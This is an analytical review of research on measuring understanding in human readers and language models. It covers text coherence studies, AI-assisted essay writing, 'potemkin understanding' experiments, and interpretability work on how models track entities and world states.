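Ozuru and colleagues gave 108 psychology undergraduates two difficult biology texts, one about how plants respond to outside stimuli and one about how animals distribute heat. Each student read one text in a coherent version and the other in a less coherent version, then answered open questions without looking back. Local bridging questions required combining information found within five or six clauses, and global ones required combining information that was further apart. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

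| Type of question | Lower knowledge, less coherent | Lower knowledge, coherent | Higher knowledge, less coherent | Higher knowledge, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 18 | 25 | 38 | 40 |
| Local bridging | 13 | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Global bridging | 7 | 12 | 20 | 20 |

The only reliable gain Ozuru and colleagues report within either knowledge group is the one from 18% to 25%. They conclude that coherence helped students understand individual ideas but not the relations between them. I think the table supports the second part of that conclusion less than they suggest. The less knowledgeable students improved from 7% to 12% on global bridging questions. Relative to the spread of scores, this gain is at least as large as the text-based one (about 0.37 standard deviations against 0.30), but the researchers left the global questions out of their follow-up analysis.

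The experiment wasn't a good test of the reversal, because even the "higher knowledge" group got only 44% of the background questions about plants right and 31% of those about heat. The coherent versions were also nearly 60% longer. This is a common problem in such research, since making a connection explicit usually takes more words.

The reversal has appeared with much younger readers. In *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*, children read stories and science texts in more and less coherent versions, and those with more knowledge understood the stories better in the less coherent version. The effect might have seemed more likely in the science texts, where prior knowledge made a bigger difference.

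The largest of these studies, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, 2020), tested 511 high school students and found no reversal. The students took a test on either ecosystems or women's suffrage, in which they had to combine and evaluate several sources, much as they would when studying or writing a paper. On ecosystems, students who read the more coherent version averaged 46.1%, and those who read the less coherent version averaged 45.3%. On women's suffrage, the averages were 33.9% and 34.4%. The effect of coherence didn't reliably depend on how much a student knew in either subject.

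McCarthy and colleagues call this a failure to replicate earlier findings. They suggest their changes to the texts may not have affected the information the questions asked about, or the guidance built into the test may have reduced the effect. Their analysis also used one comprehension score for each subject, so it couldn't show the textbase and situation model changing in opposite directions. They cite earlier work in which the effect of coherence depended on reading skill as well as knowledge, so the effect would be harder to find in a mixed group of students.

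Together, the results suggest that knowledgeable readers sometimes learn more from a text that leaves connections out. They don't establish when this happens or which measures will show it, so this effect is weak evidence that problem solving and recall test different levels of understanding.

Long and colleagues looked for the difference in memory instead, by having readers study summaries of *Star Trek* episodes. The less coherent versions might call one character Geordi, LaForge and the chief engineer without saying that these were the same person. When readers recognised a sentence, they said whether they *remembered* the experience of reading it or simply *knew* that they had read it. Long and colleagues expected a situation model to produce more remembering, because it connects a sentence with many other things in memory.

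An earlier experiment by Long and Prat had a similar result. People who knew a lot about *Star Trek* recognised no more of the sentences than other people, but were more likely to report vivid memories of those from a *Star Trek* story. The two groups didn't differ in this way for a psychology chapter, so the experts weren't just more willing to say they remembered things. In the second experiment of 2006, Long and colleagues estimated recollection and familiarity by a different method, and found that knowledge and coherence interacted in their effect on recollection but not on familiarity.

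These results fit the idea of two levels, but Long and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions also fit a single scale of memory strength. On that view, people say "remember" when a memory is strong and "know" when it is weaker. A vivid memory also doesn't necessarily reflect understanding, since an expert may remember a sentence clearly because it reminded them of a favourite episode, without having followed the plot.

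### Scoring how a reader groups concepts

To score a sorting test, an experimenter compares the reader's groups with a reference sort, usually one based on experts' judgements or an analysis of the text. One simple method takes every pair of concepts and checks whether both sorts treat it in the same way, by putting the two together or keeping them apart:

agreement = pairs that both sorts treat alike ÷ all pairs

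Five concepts from the pond passage make ten pairs. Here are the sorts of two hypothetical readers, a beginner and an experienced pond keeper:

| Sort | Groups | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | fertiliser, algae, bacteria / reeds, fountain | 10/10 |
| Beginner, before reading | algae, bacteria, reeds / fertiliser, fountain | 4/10 |
| Beginner, after reading | fertiliser, algae, bacteria / reeds / fountain | 9/10 |
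| Pond keeper, before reading | fertiliser, algae, bacteria / reeds, fountain | 10/10 |
| Pond keeper, after reading | fertiliser, algae, bacteria / reeds, fountain | 10/10 |

The beginner's first sort agrees with the reference on only four pairs: it puts algae with bacteria, and it separates fertiliser from reeds, algae from the fountain, and bacteria from the fountain. The beginner's sort after reading differs from the reference only in separating reeds from the fountain.

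An agreement of 4/10 is worse than chance. Randomly dividing the five cards into a group of three and a group of two would give an average agreement of 5.2/10, because many pairs would be apart in both sorts by chance. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected from random sorting.

In a rating test, readers judge how closely related each pair of concepts is. The score can be the correlation between their ratings and the reference ratings. Ratings give more detail than groups but take longer, because even eleven concepts make 55 pairs.

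Davis tested 236 ninth-graders, who read a short text on either a familiar or an unfamiliar topic and then rated 11 concepts on a computer. One part of the score measured connections in the textbase, and students who read a more coherent text did better on it. Another part measured connections in the situation model, and students who read about the familiar topic did better on that part.

This is the pattern Davis predicted, and it is useful evidence that the two parts of the score are affected by different things. But familiarity could raise the situation score even if students learned nothing from the text. The pond keeper in the example had a perfect score both before and after reading, while the beginner learned much more but finished with a lower score. A sorting or rating score therefore shows what a reader knows by the end, which may have little to do with how well they understood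 the text.

Prior knowledge causes the same trouble in tests of problem solving. McCarthy and colleagues found that students' conceptual knowledge of science predicted their scores on the test about women's suffrage about as strongly as their conceptual knowledge of history did. They suggest that students may have drawn on general knowledge to understand an unfamiliar topic. The science questions may also have measured something broader, such as reasoning ability or effort.

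One solution is to test people before and after reading and score the change. In the example, the beginner gains 0.5 and the pond keeper gains nothing. However, an expert with a perfect score on the first test cannot score higher on the second, and the first test may show readers what to look for in the text. A comparison group should take both tests but read about something else in between.

A better solution is to write about an invented pond where the usual relations don't hold, just as a test can use an invented notation instead of LISP. If the pond's reeds release a substance that feeds the algae, the correct sort groups the reeds with the fertiliser, and even a pond keeper would have to read the text to know that.

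### Students who can write with AI

A fluent essay used to be some evidence that a student had worked through the material, but it is much weaker evidence when a language model may have written it. Casto and colleagues hope this problem will lead education researchers to better measures of understanding. A teacher who doubts an essay can ask the student to recall it, set a new problem to solve without AI, or ask follow-up questions in person.

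The first method can produce large differences. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT reported an experiment in which 54 people wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 people who had used ChatGPT had difficulty quoting from their essays, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

Asking people to quote a text tests their memory of its wording, which is weak evidence of how well they understood it. People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they accepted from someone else, so a failure to quote may mainly show who chose the words. A student might forget every sentence of an essay and still be able to defend its argument. It would be more useful to ask the student which of the essay's claims would have to change if one of its facts turned out to be false.

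Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested unaided performance in mathematics in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, also published in 2025. During practice sessions, some students used an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some used a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and the rest had no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. The table compares the two groups that practised with AI to the students who practised without it.

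| Tool used in practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% higher | no reliable difference |

The students with the ordinary chat version did better in practice and worse in the exam, so their practice scores were a poor guide to what they had learned. Researchers looked for the same pattern, one score rising while another fell, in readers of coherent texts, but the explanation here is much simpler, because the tool could supply answers during practice and not during the exam. The exam shows that these students could do less mathematics by themselves, but not how deeply any of them understood it, because a student can often solve a familiar type of problem by following a memorised procedure.

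An examiner can adapt follow-up questions to a student's answers. If a student gives a well-rehearsed explanation of why fertiliser harms fish, the examiner can ask what would happen if the algae were poisoned, and then what would happen if the pond also had a fountain. A student who has only memorised the explanation is unlikely to answer several such questions well. But nervous students may do badly even when they understand the material, and examiners may give away more of the answer to some students than to others.

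A short conversation also contains few questions, which makes an individual's score unreliable. If a student could answer a proportion p of all the suitable questions, and the examiner picks n of them at random, then:

standard deviation of the score = √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

For a student who could answer half the questions, the standard error of the proportion correct is 0.25 with four questions and 0.125 with 16. With four, the student has a one in 16 chance of getting them all right and the same chance of getting them all wrong. Careful marking doesn't solve this problem. Ozuru and colleagues report that two people marking their open questions agreed more than 95% of the time, but each student answered only four questions of each type on each text. Individual scores based on so few questions are imprecise, though averages over 108 students can still be informative.

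Education research hasn't yet supplied the measure that Casto and colleagues want. Tests based on new problems and on changes in sorting seem to me the best candidates so far, provided that readers can't answer from prior knowledge. The tests would need many more questions per text than these studies used, and researchers would need to show that readers who pass one test also pass the other for the same text.

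## Correct explanations followed by wrong uses

An examiner who suspects that a student has memorised an explanation can ask the student to use it. Researchers can test a language model the same way, and they have more reason to, because current models explain almost anything fluently. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that people usually take an expert's explanation as evidence that the expert understands the causes involved. That inference is doubtful for a language model.

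In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the legend of Potemkin's fake villages, and argue that no person would give the same combination of answers.

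### Why a short exam can be enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can choose a handful of questions that catch them all. The same questions may miss a model's mistakes if those mistakes are different from people's.

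To make this precise, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as poems and definitions. An *interpretation* f gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* S is then a minimal set of texts for which:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

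In other words, a person who judges every text in S correctly must have the concept right. Here is a small example with three poems, three mistakes that people might make, and one that they wouldn't:

| Poem | Correct (5-7-5) | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | "5-7-5, about nature" | "5-7-5, no frogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a frog, 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| About a frog, 5-8-5 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
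| About a bus, 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

If people make only the first three mistakes, the last two poems form a keystone set, because each mistake gives a wrong answer on at least one of them. Neither poem is enough alone. A model with the strange rule about frogs judges both poems correctly and then rejects a good haiku. That haiku is a *potemkin*, a text that the model gets wrong even though the model passed the keystone set.

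Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam for people is valid for models if models have the same set of possible interpretations as people. This condition is stricter than necessary. The exam also works if models make only some of the mistakes people make, or if their new mistakes happen to produce a wrong answer to at least one question in S. These conditions are hard to check in practice because nobody has a list of the possible interpretations for either people or models.

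### Thirty-two concepts

For the experiment, a correct definition served as the keystone. Seven models defined 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks:

- In classification, the model said whether an example was an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
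- In generation, it produced an instance under extra conditions. It might have to illustrate a literary technique with an example about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity".
- In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a part missing.

The measure counts only the concepts that a model had defined correctly:

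potemkin rate = wrong uses ÷ all uses of correctly defined concepts

A model that guesses yes or no will be right half the time, so the classification error rate needs adjusting. Suppose a model guesses on a proportion g of the questions and gets the rest right. Its error rate is g/2, so doubling the error rate gives g. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the classification error rates, so that 1 means no better than guessing. They did not adjust the rates for the other two tasks, because guessing will hardly ever produce a valid sonnet.

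The table shows the classification results both ways. The rows for the three subjects are simple averages over the seven models.

| Subject | Classification errors | Classification, doubled | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 0.55 | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 0.42 | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 0.69 | 16% | 29% |
| Overall, as published | 28% | 0.55 | 40% | 40% |

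*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the failures look bigger and the tables harder to read. It halves the doubled rates to undo this, but it also halves the generation and editing rates, which were never doubled. Two of the models had a generation error rate of 1.00 in game theory, which means they failed every time, but halving that rate implies they failed only half the time. The critique's first overall error rate, 28%, is correct, but the rates for generation and editing should each be 40%, not 20%.

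The ranking of subjects reversed between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. Models were best at recognising game-theory concepts and worst at generating examples of them, while the reverse was true for psychological biases. If the rates measured how well the models understood each subject, we would expect the tasks to agree better, so some of the difference must come from the tasks themselves. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject.

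Some of the generation tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. A model might have to construct a 3 × 3 game with a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where no player can gain without another losing) and no repeated numbers. One condition looks impossible if taken literally, because it requires every payoff in a symmetric game to be unique across both players, but in a symmetric game each player's payoffs are also the other's. Symmetric games were one of the nine concepts, so this condition can account for at most about 11 of the 71 percentage points.

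The classification errors on psychological biases are hard to interpret too. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of three psychologists. The psychologists had a definition of the bias in front of them, but the question the paper quotes for the models gives only the concept's name.

### Whether a model agrees with its own examples

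A model that misuses a concept may have a slightly wrong but stable idea of it, or it may apply different standards at different times. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept, 2,880 examples in all. In separate queries, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. A model that always answered yes would contradict its own labels 50% of the time.

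The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average (0.22 after doubling). The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, and in game theory Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than guessing. Models this inconsistent can't have had a stable but mistaken idea of each concept. A low rate shows less, because a model that always treated haiku as having a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would never contradict itself.

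Another test used benchmark questions that a model had answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions and answered them, wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer, and then graded both versions in separate queries. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong.

The table gives the percentage of disagreement in each test for four of the models, without doubling. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini also reasons before it answers.

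| Model | Disagrees about its own examples | Misgrades its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |

The LessWrong critique raises the question of why the reasoning models were more consistent about examples but no better at grading. One possible reason is that each model wrote its own exam, and a more capable model may have written harder questions. A lenient grader would also pass many of the subtly wrong answers.

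Mancoridis and colleagues call the grading result a lower bound on potemkins, because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. But the method also counts cases that needn't involve a misunderstood concept, such as a slip in arithmetic, or a model failing to insert an error when told to and then rightly grading the answer as correct. The result therefore supports only the weaker claim of a lower bound on mistakes of some kind.

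### What the definition was worth

The most serious objection in the LessWrong critique is that people memorise definitions too. A student can memorise the definition of Pareto optimality the night before an exam and still fail to recognise a case of it. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it isn't a potemkin in the formal sense. The failures are still real, but the claim that no human would answer this way is then unsupported.

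Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a realistic keystone might include several questions. They ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly before it received credit for the concept, and this improved the results only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

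The objection also limits what the experiment can show about existing exams. The university-level exams in the paper's argument require students to solve problems, whereas the experiment certified models by the definitions they gave, so a gap between defining a concept and using it doesn't show that a good score on a problem-based exam is meaningless.

It is also unclear how well people would do on these tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. They print persuasive examples, but they selected them for that purpose. The critique includes a guess that people's error rate would be below 20% to 30%, but nobody measured it. The right comparison would give the same tasks to people who had correctly defined, say, anacoluthon (a sudden break in grammatical structure). Tests that give people new problems after they read a text already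 show that people can often repeat what they can't apply.

This dispute reflects a philosophical question about what understanding is. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish accounts that define understanding as having the right internal representation from accounts that define it as being able to do the right things. They imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and suggest that we might hesitate to say this person understands the law. Wrong uses are direct evidence against understanding if it is an ability, but if it is a representation, they might only mean that the person or model had the representation and failed to use it.

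### Newer and reasoning models

The models in the original experiment are about two years old. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven that reasoned before answering, had the lowest doubled classification rate (0.47) but tied for the highest editing rate (0.52). Its generation rate was 0.39, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning of that generation didn't remove the gap.

Work from 2026 suggests that part of the gap comes from how the model has to give its answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models simple rules, such as "contains a double letter", and a list of 15 words. The models either judged whether one word fitted, listed all the words that fitted, or wrote the rule as a short program. The score was F1, which is 1 for a perfect set and falls for each missing or extra member:

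F1 = 2 × correct members chosen ÷ (members chosen + true members)

From the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. When the same models wrote the rule as a program, the program's output scored about 0.99, so it would be odd to conclude from the lower scores that the models misunderstood what a double letter is.

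When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its gap between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008 on these rules. On a harder task, writing tests that accept every correct version of a program, reasoning reduced the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.274 to 0.096 but didn't help GPT-5.1. These reductions count against explanations that treat the problem as permanent. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the gap to the architecture of language models, which it says keeps explaining and doing on separate, uncoordinated pathways. If the architecture were the only cause, a model shouldn't be able to nearly close the gap by writing out its reasoning.

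A model can score equally well on explaining strategies and using them, yet fail to use the ones it explained correctly. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models described and then carried out strategies for sellers who compete by choosing a location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy up to a third of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini scored 25.9% on both tasks in one condition, and the paper says that this closed the gap. But the table with those scores lists a gap of 14.8%, which makes sense only if it counts cases where the model described a correct strategy but didn't carry one out. On that reading, the model described a correct strategy in seven of the 27 cases and carried one out in seven, but did both in only three. A fair test therefore has to compare explanation and use within each case.

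Models also still contradict their own examples. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) covers 10 models, 491 concepts and 3,951 comparisons, and finds that self-agreement varies with the model and the kind of test. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that they all applied.

Recent models can also have trouble with definitions themselves. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5.2 and two versions of Claude 4.6, spotted the false definitions well but also rejected many correct ones. The exception, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to accept definitions even after noting problems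 with them. Reasoning didn't consistently help.

Flaws in the test materials may explain some of this. One false definition begins "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which a reader could reject for its awkwardness alone. The printed prompt also has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If the term was missing, a model could hardly know whether the definition was correct. Still, the formal framework is about judging texts, including definitions, and a model that writes a good definition may not judge one reliably.

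### People who overrate their explanations

People have a gap of their own. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the belief that one can explain something in more depth than one can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
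2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding higher before they tried to explain something than afterwards. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts work. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI may make this illusion worse, because people may feel they know whatever they can quickly look up.

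This only partly resembles potemkin understanding. Rozenblit and Keil compared people's confidence with their explanations, while the potemkin experiment compared models' explanations of concepts with their use of them. The failures are also nearly opposite. A person can zip up a coat every morning without being able to explain the zipper, whereas GPT-4o gave a correct explanation and couldn't apply it. The human results show that a feeling of understanding is unreliable, but they don't measure how often people misapply a concept they have explained correctly.

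### From concepts to the situation in a text

Knowing what a haiku is doesn't require a situation model, because the concept isn't about any particular people, places or events. Neither passing nor failing every task in the potemkin experiment would show whether a model can follow Ana's story and keep track of the key.

To apply the test to a story, an experimenter can treat each possible reading as an interpretation. Two likely misreadings of Ana's story are that the key is still on the shelf and that Ana knows where the tin has gone. "Where is the key?" detects the first, and "Where does Ana expect to find it?" the second. If people made no other mistakes, these two questions would be a keystone set for the story.

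The reader would then explain why Ana goes to the shelf and answer questions that use the explanation. If she had seen her brother through the window as he carried the tin downstairs, where would she have gone? If he now brings her the tin, does she have the key? A model that explains her mistake correctly but answers "the shelf" to the first question has not connected the explanation with the situation.

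*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) comes close to such a test. It uses SimpleToM, a set of stories with questions about what a character knows, what they will do and how to judge their behaviour. A Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but got 27.5% of the other questions right. Across models, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. Interventions to draw out the models' knowledge closed part of the gap, so at least some of the failures came from models not using information they could give when asked.

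The 99.4% means little unless some of the stories include a character who does know, like the true-belief controls in false belief tasks. The experimenter should also count a wrong use only if the same model has explained the same story correctly.

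## Right answers from different internal procedures

A model that explains a story and uses the explanation correctly could have reached its answers in two different ways. It could keep a record of the scene and update it after each sentence, or it could leave the sentences as they are and gather the relevant ones when a question arrives. Both methods give the right answers if carried out correctly, so you can't tell from the answers which one the model used.

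The second method suits a language model because the model can still draw on the whole text when it answers. To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to examine its internal activity. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token in a series of steps called layers.

### Searching for the whole scene

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined models doing the boxes task, in which objects go into, out of and between seven numbered boxes. They mainly studied Code Llama with 13 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", so the text didn't show which box mattered until the last few words.

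If the model kept a running record, its activity at the end should show where every object was. Tang and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on that activity. A global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held a particular object, if any. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the last sentence. For objects mentioned in the story, the global probes for Code Llama stayed below 0.3 accuracy, while the local probes approached 0.9. The larger Llama showed the same pattern. The models seem to work out the contents of one box when asked about it, without keeping a record of all seven.

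The two numbers make the contrast look larger than it is, because guessing gives about 0.12 on the global task and 0.5 on the local one. A local probe that always answered "not here" would score above 0.5, since any one box holds only about a seventh of the objects. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were actually there. These figures are more informative, and both are well above chance. The model therefore did have information about the right box, but it was far from complete.

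Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model processed the events in order after the question appeared. If it did, the earlier contents of the box should have been easiest to read from earlier layers and the final contents from later ones. They found no such progression and concluded that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel.

A low probe score doesn't prove that information is missing, because a different probe may find it. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, read object locations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it processed simple stories about people carrying things between rooms. A linear probe, the simplest kind, was right 42.0% of the time. Liu then trained a more elaborate decoder to work out where each person was and who held each object, and applied a fixed rule:

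location of an object = location of its holder, if somebody holds it; otherwise, its previous location

This decoder was right 98.1% of the time, and 97.3% when it used no information from later sentences. A version that treated each sentence separately was right only 46.2% of the time, so most of the improvement came from carrying information forward from one sentence to the next. The model's activity after a sentence apparently shows what has just changed, and the decoder uses those changes to keep the record. Neither the 42% nor the 98% result is enough to tell whether the model keeps such a record itself.

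### Swapping two boxes

Experiments that change a model's activity give better evidence than probes, because they show which information the model uses. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports such experiments on four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In one example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model reads an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, and then has to say what Box R contains.

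A model could rewrite its record of the scene at the swap, so that R now goes with the sock. Oh and Demberg identify this possibility with a situation model in Johnson-Laird's sense. The alternative is to leave the original pairs alone and redirect the search when the question comes:

box to look up = S, if the question is about R; R, if it is about S; otherwise, the box in the question

The researchers copied the model's internal activity from one version of a story into another, one position at a time, and observed how the answer changed. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it. If the model had rewritten the scene, that information should have passed through an updated record of Box R. Changing the activity just before the answer also had more effect than changing it at the end of the swap sentence. Both results favour the explanation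 that the model redirected its search rather than rewriting the scene.

In Gemma 2, they traced most of the model's performance on the task to 38 of its 672 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. With only those heads working normally, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38. As far as the experiments show, the full model reached its correct answers without first building a representation of the swapped scene.

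### A removal that applies everywhere

A model that gathers facts late can still combine them badly. Tang and colleagues found that models do this with removals. They compared how highly a model ranked an object as the next word with and without a sentence that removed the object from a box. The removal lowered the object's rank relative to other objects even when the question was about a different box.

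They then looked for a signal in the removal sentence. Probes could detect, at both the object's name and the box number, that the object had been removed from a particular box. Erasing the signal at the box number had no effect on the answer, but erasing it at the name often made the model list the removed object again. The model used a tag on the object's name that made the object a less likely answer for any box. It didn't use the information about which box the object had left.

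The original boxes task couldn't expose this fault. Every story had at most one object of each kind, so once somebody removed the jar from Box 2, no box contained a jar. A model could therefore ignore the box number in every removal and still answer correctly.

Tang and colleagues therefore wrote new items in which the box number matters. One of them begins with a pill in Box 0, and a jar and another pill in Box 3:

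| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 3 | Tagged as removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | pill | jar, pill | nothing |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 | empty | jar, pill | pill |

When the story continues "Box 3 contains the", the right answer is the jar and the pill. A model that relies on the tag will leave out the pill, although nobody has touched Box 3.

Tang and colleagues tested 300 items of each of three types. The failure rate is the proportion of items in which the model wrongly left out the object. The last two columns give the proportion of those failures that they corrected by erasing the tag.

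| Test | Right answer | Failure, 13B | Failure, 70B | Corrected, 13B | Corrected, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | hat | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| The story removes a pill from Box 0, and Box 3 holds a jar and another pill. What is in Box 3? | jar, pill | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| The story removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 with an apple. What is in Box 0? | apple, peach | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

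The test with the two pills is the cleanest. The instruction about the hat is odd because the hat isn't in the box it is supposed to be removed from. A person might assume that the writer had confused the boxes and meant the hat in Box 3, so some of the failures on that test may be reasonable readings. People should take the same test before anyone treats 0.49 as a measure of poor tracking. The peach test is fair, but the larger model almost always passed it, so its answers can't depend on the tag alone.

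Some failures may also reflect general weakness. On the ordinary task, when Llama 3.1 simply continued the text, it gave exactly the right contents after one relevant operation only 28.8% of the time, compared with 91.3% after two worked examples. Part of the difference comes from empty boxes, for which "contains the" has no natural ending. The new tests used plain continuation, so their results may overstate how often the model would fail with a better prompt. Code Llama named 83% of the correct objects on items with one ordinary removal, but only 50% on the hat items.

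### What erasing the tag proves

In both models, erasing the tag corrected nearly three-quarters of the failures with the two pills. This is good evidence that the tag caused many of them. A probe alone couldn't show that, because it can also detect signals that go unused, like the one at the box number.

The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Tang and colleagues report results from the layer where erasing worked best. The larger model's 0.50 on the peach test means very little, because a failure rate of 0.01 on 300 items is only about three failures. The smaller model's 0.24 on that test is more informative. To pass the peach test, a model has to represent that the removal came before the return, and erasing a tag doesn't supply that order.

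The intervention also does not give the model a better method. The experimenters erased the tag only where they knew it had caused an error. In ordinary stories, erasing it makes the model list objects that really have been removed, so a model without the tag would make the opposite mistake. A proper fix would link each removal to the box it happened in.

The experiment is most useful for the stories it adds to behavioural testing. Adding more operations to the original task would have made it harder but would never have distinguished between removal from one box and removal from the world. The researchers knew which stories to write because they knew how the model worked, and anyone can now give those stories to a model whose internal activity they can't see.

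### A board inside a game-playing model

Some models seem to keep a running record of a small, closed world. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it almost always chose a legal next move, even after openings left out of its training.

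*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence that Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of Othello moves, tracks the board. Li's linear probes did badly at reading the state of the 64 squares, but more complex probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When researchers changed the model's internal record of a square, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, which shows that it uses this record to choose its moves.

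The model may not always use the record. Nanda and colleagues saw it rely on the record less near the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules are good enough when few squares are left.

A legal move is weak evidence that a model represents the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

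### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter measures that need no access to the model's activity. The measures resemble paraphrase consistency and sensitivity to minimal changes, but apply to situations instead of sentences.

*Compression* tests whether a model treats two descriptions of the same situation alike. The experimenter finds two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one street corner, and samples ways to continue. The model fails if it accepts at least one of these continuations after one sequence but not after the other.

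*Distinction* tests whether the model separates different situations. The experimenter finds continuations that are possible from one state but not from another, and calculates:

distinction recall = such continuations that the model accepts only from the right state ÷ all such continuations

The models learned from directions for taxi journeys on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Some were trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after the map's distances had been randomly altered, and some on random walks. The last column of the table shows whether a model still produced valid routes when the experimenters replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one 10% of the time.

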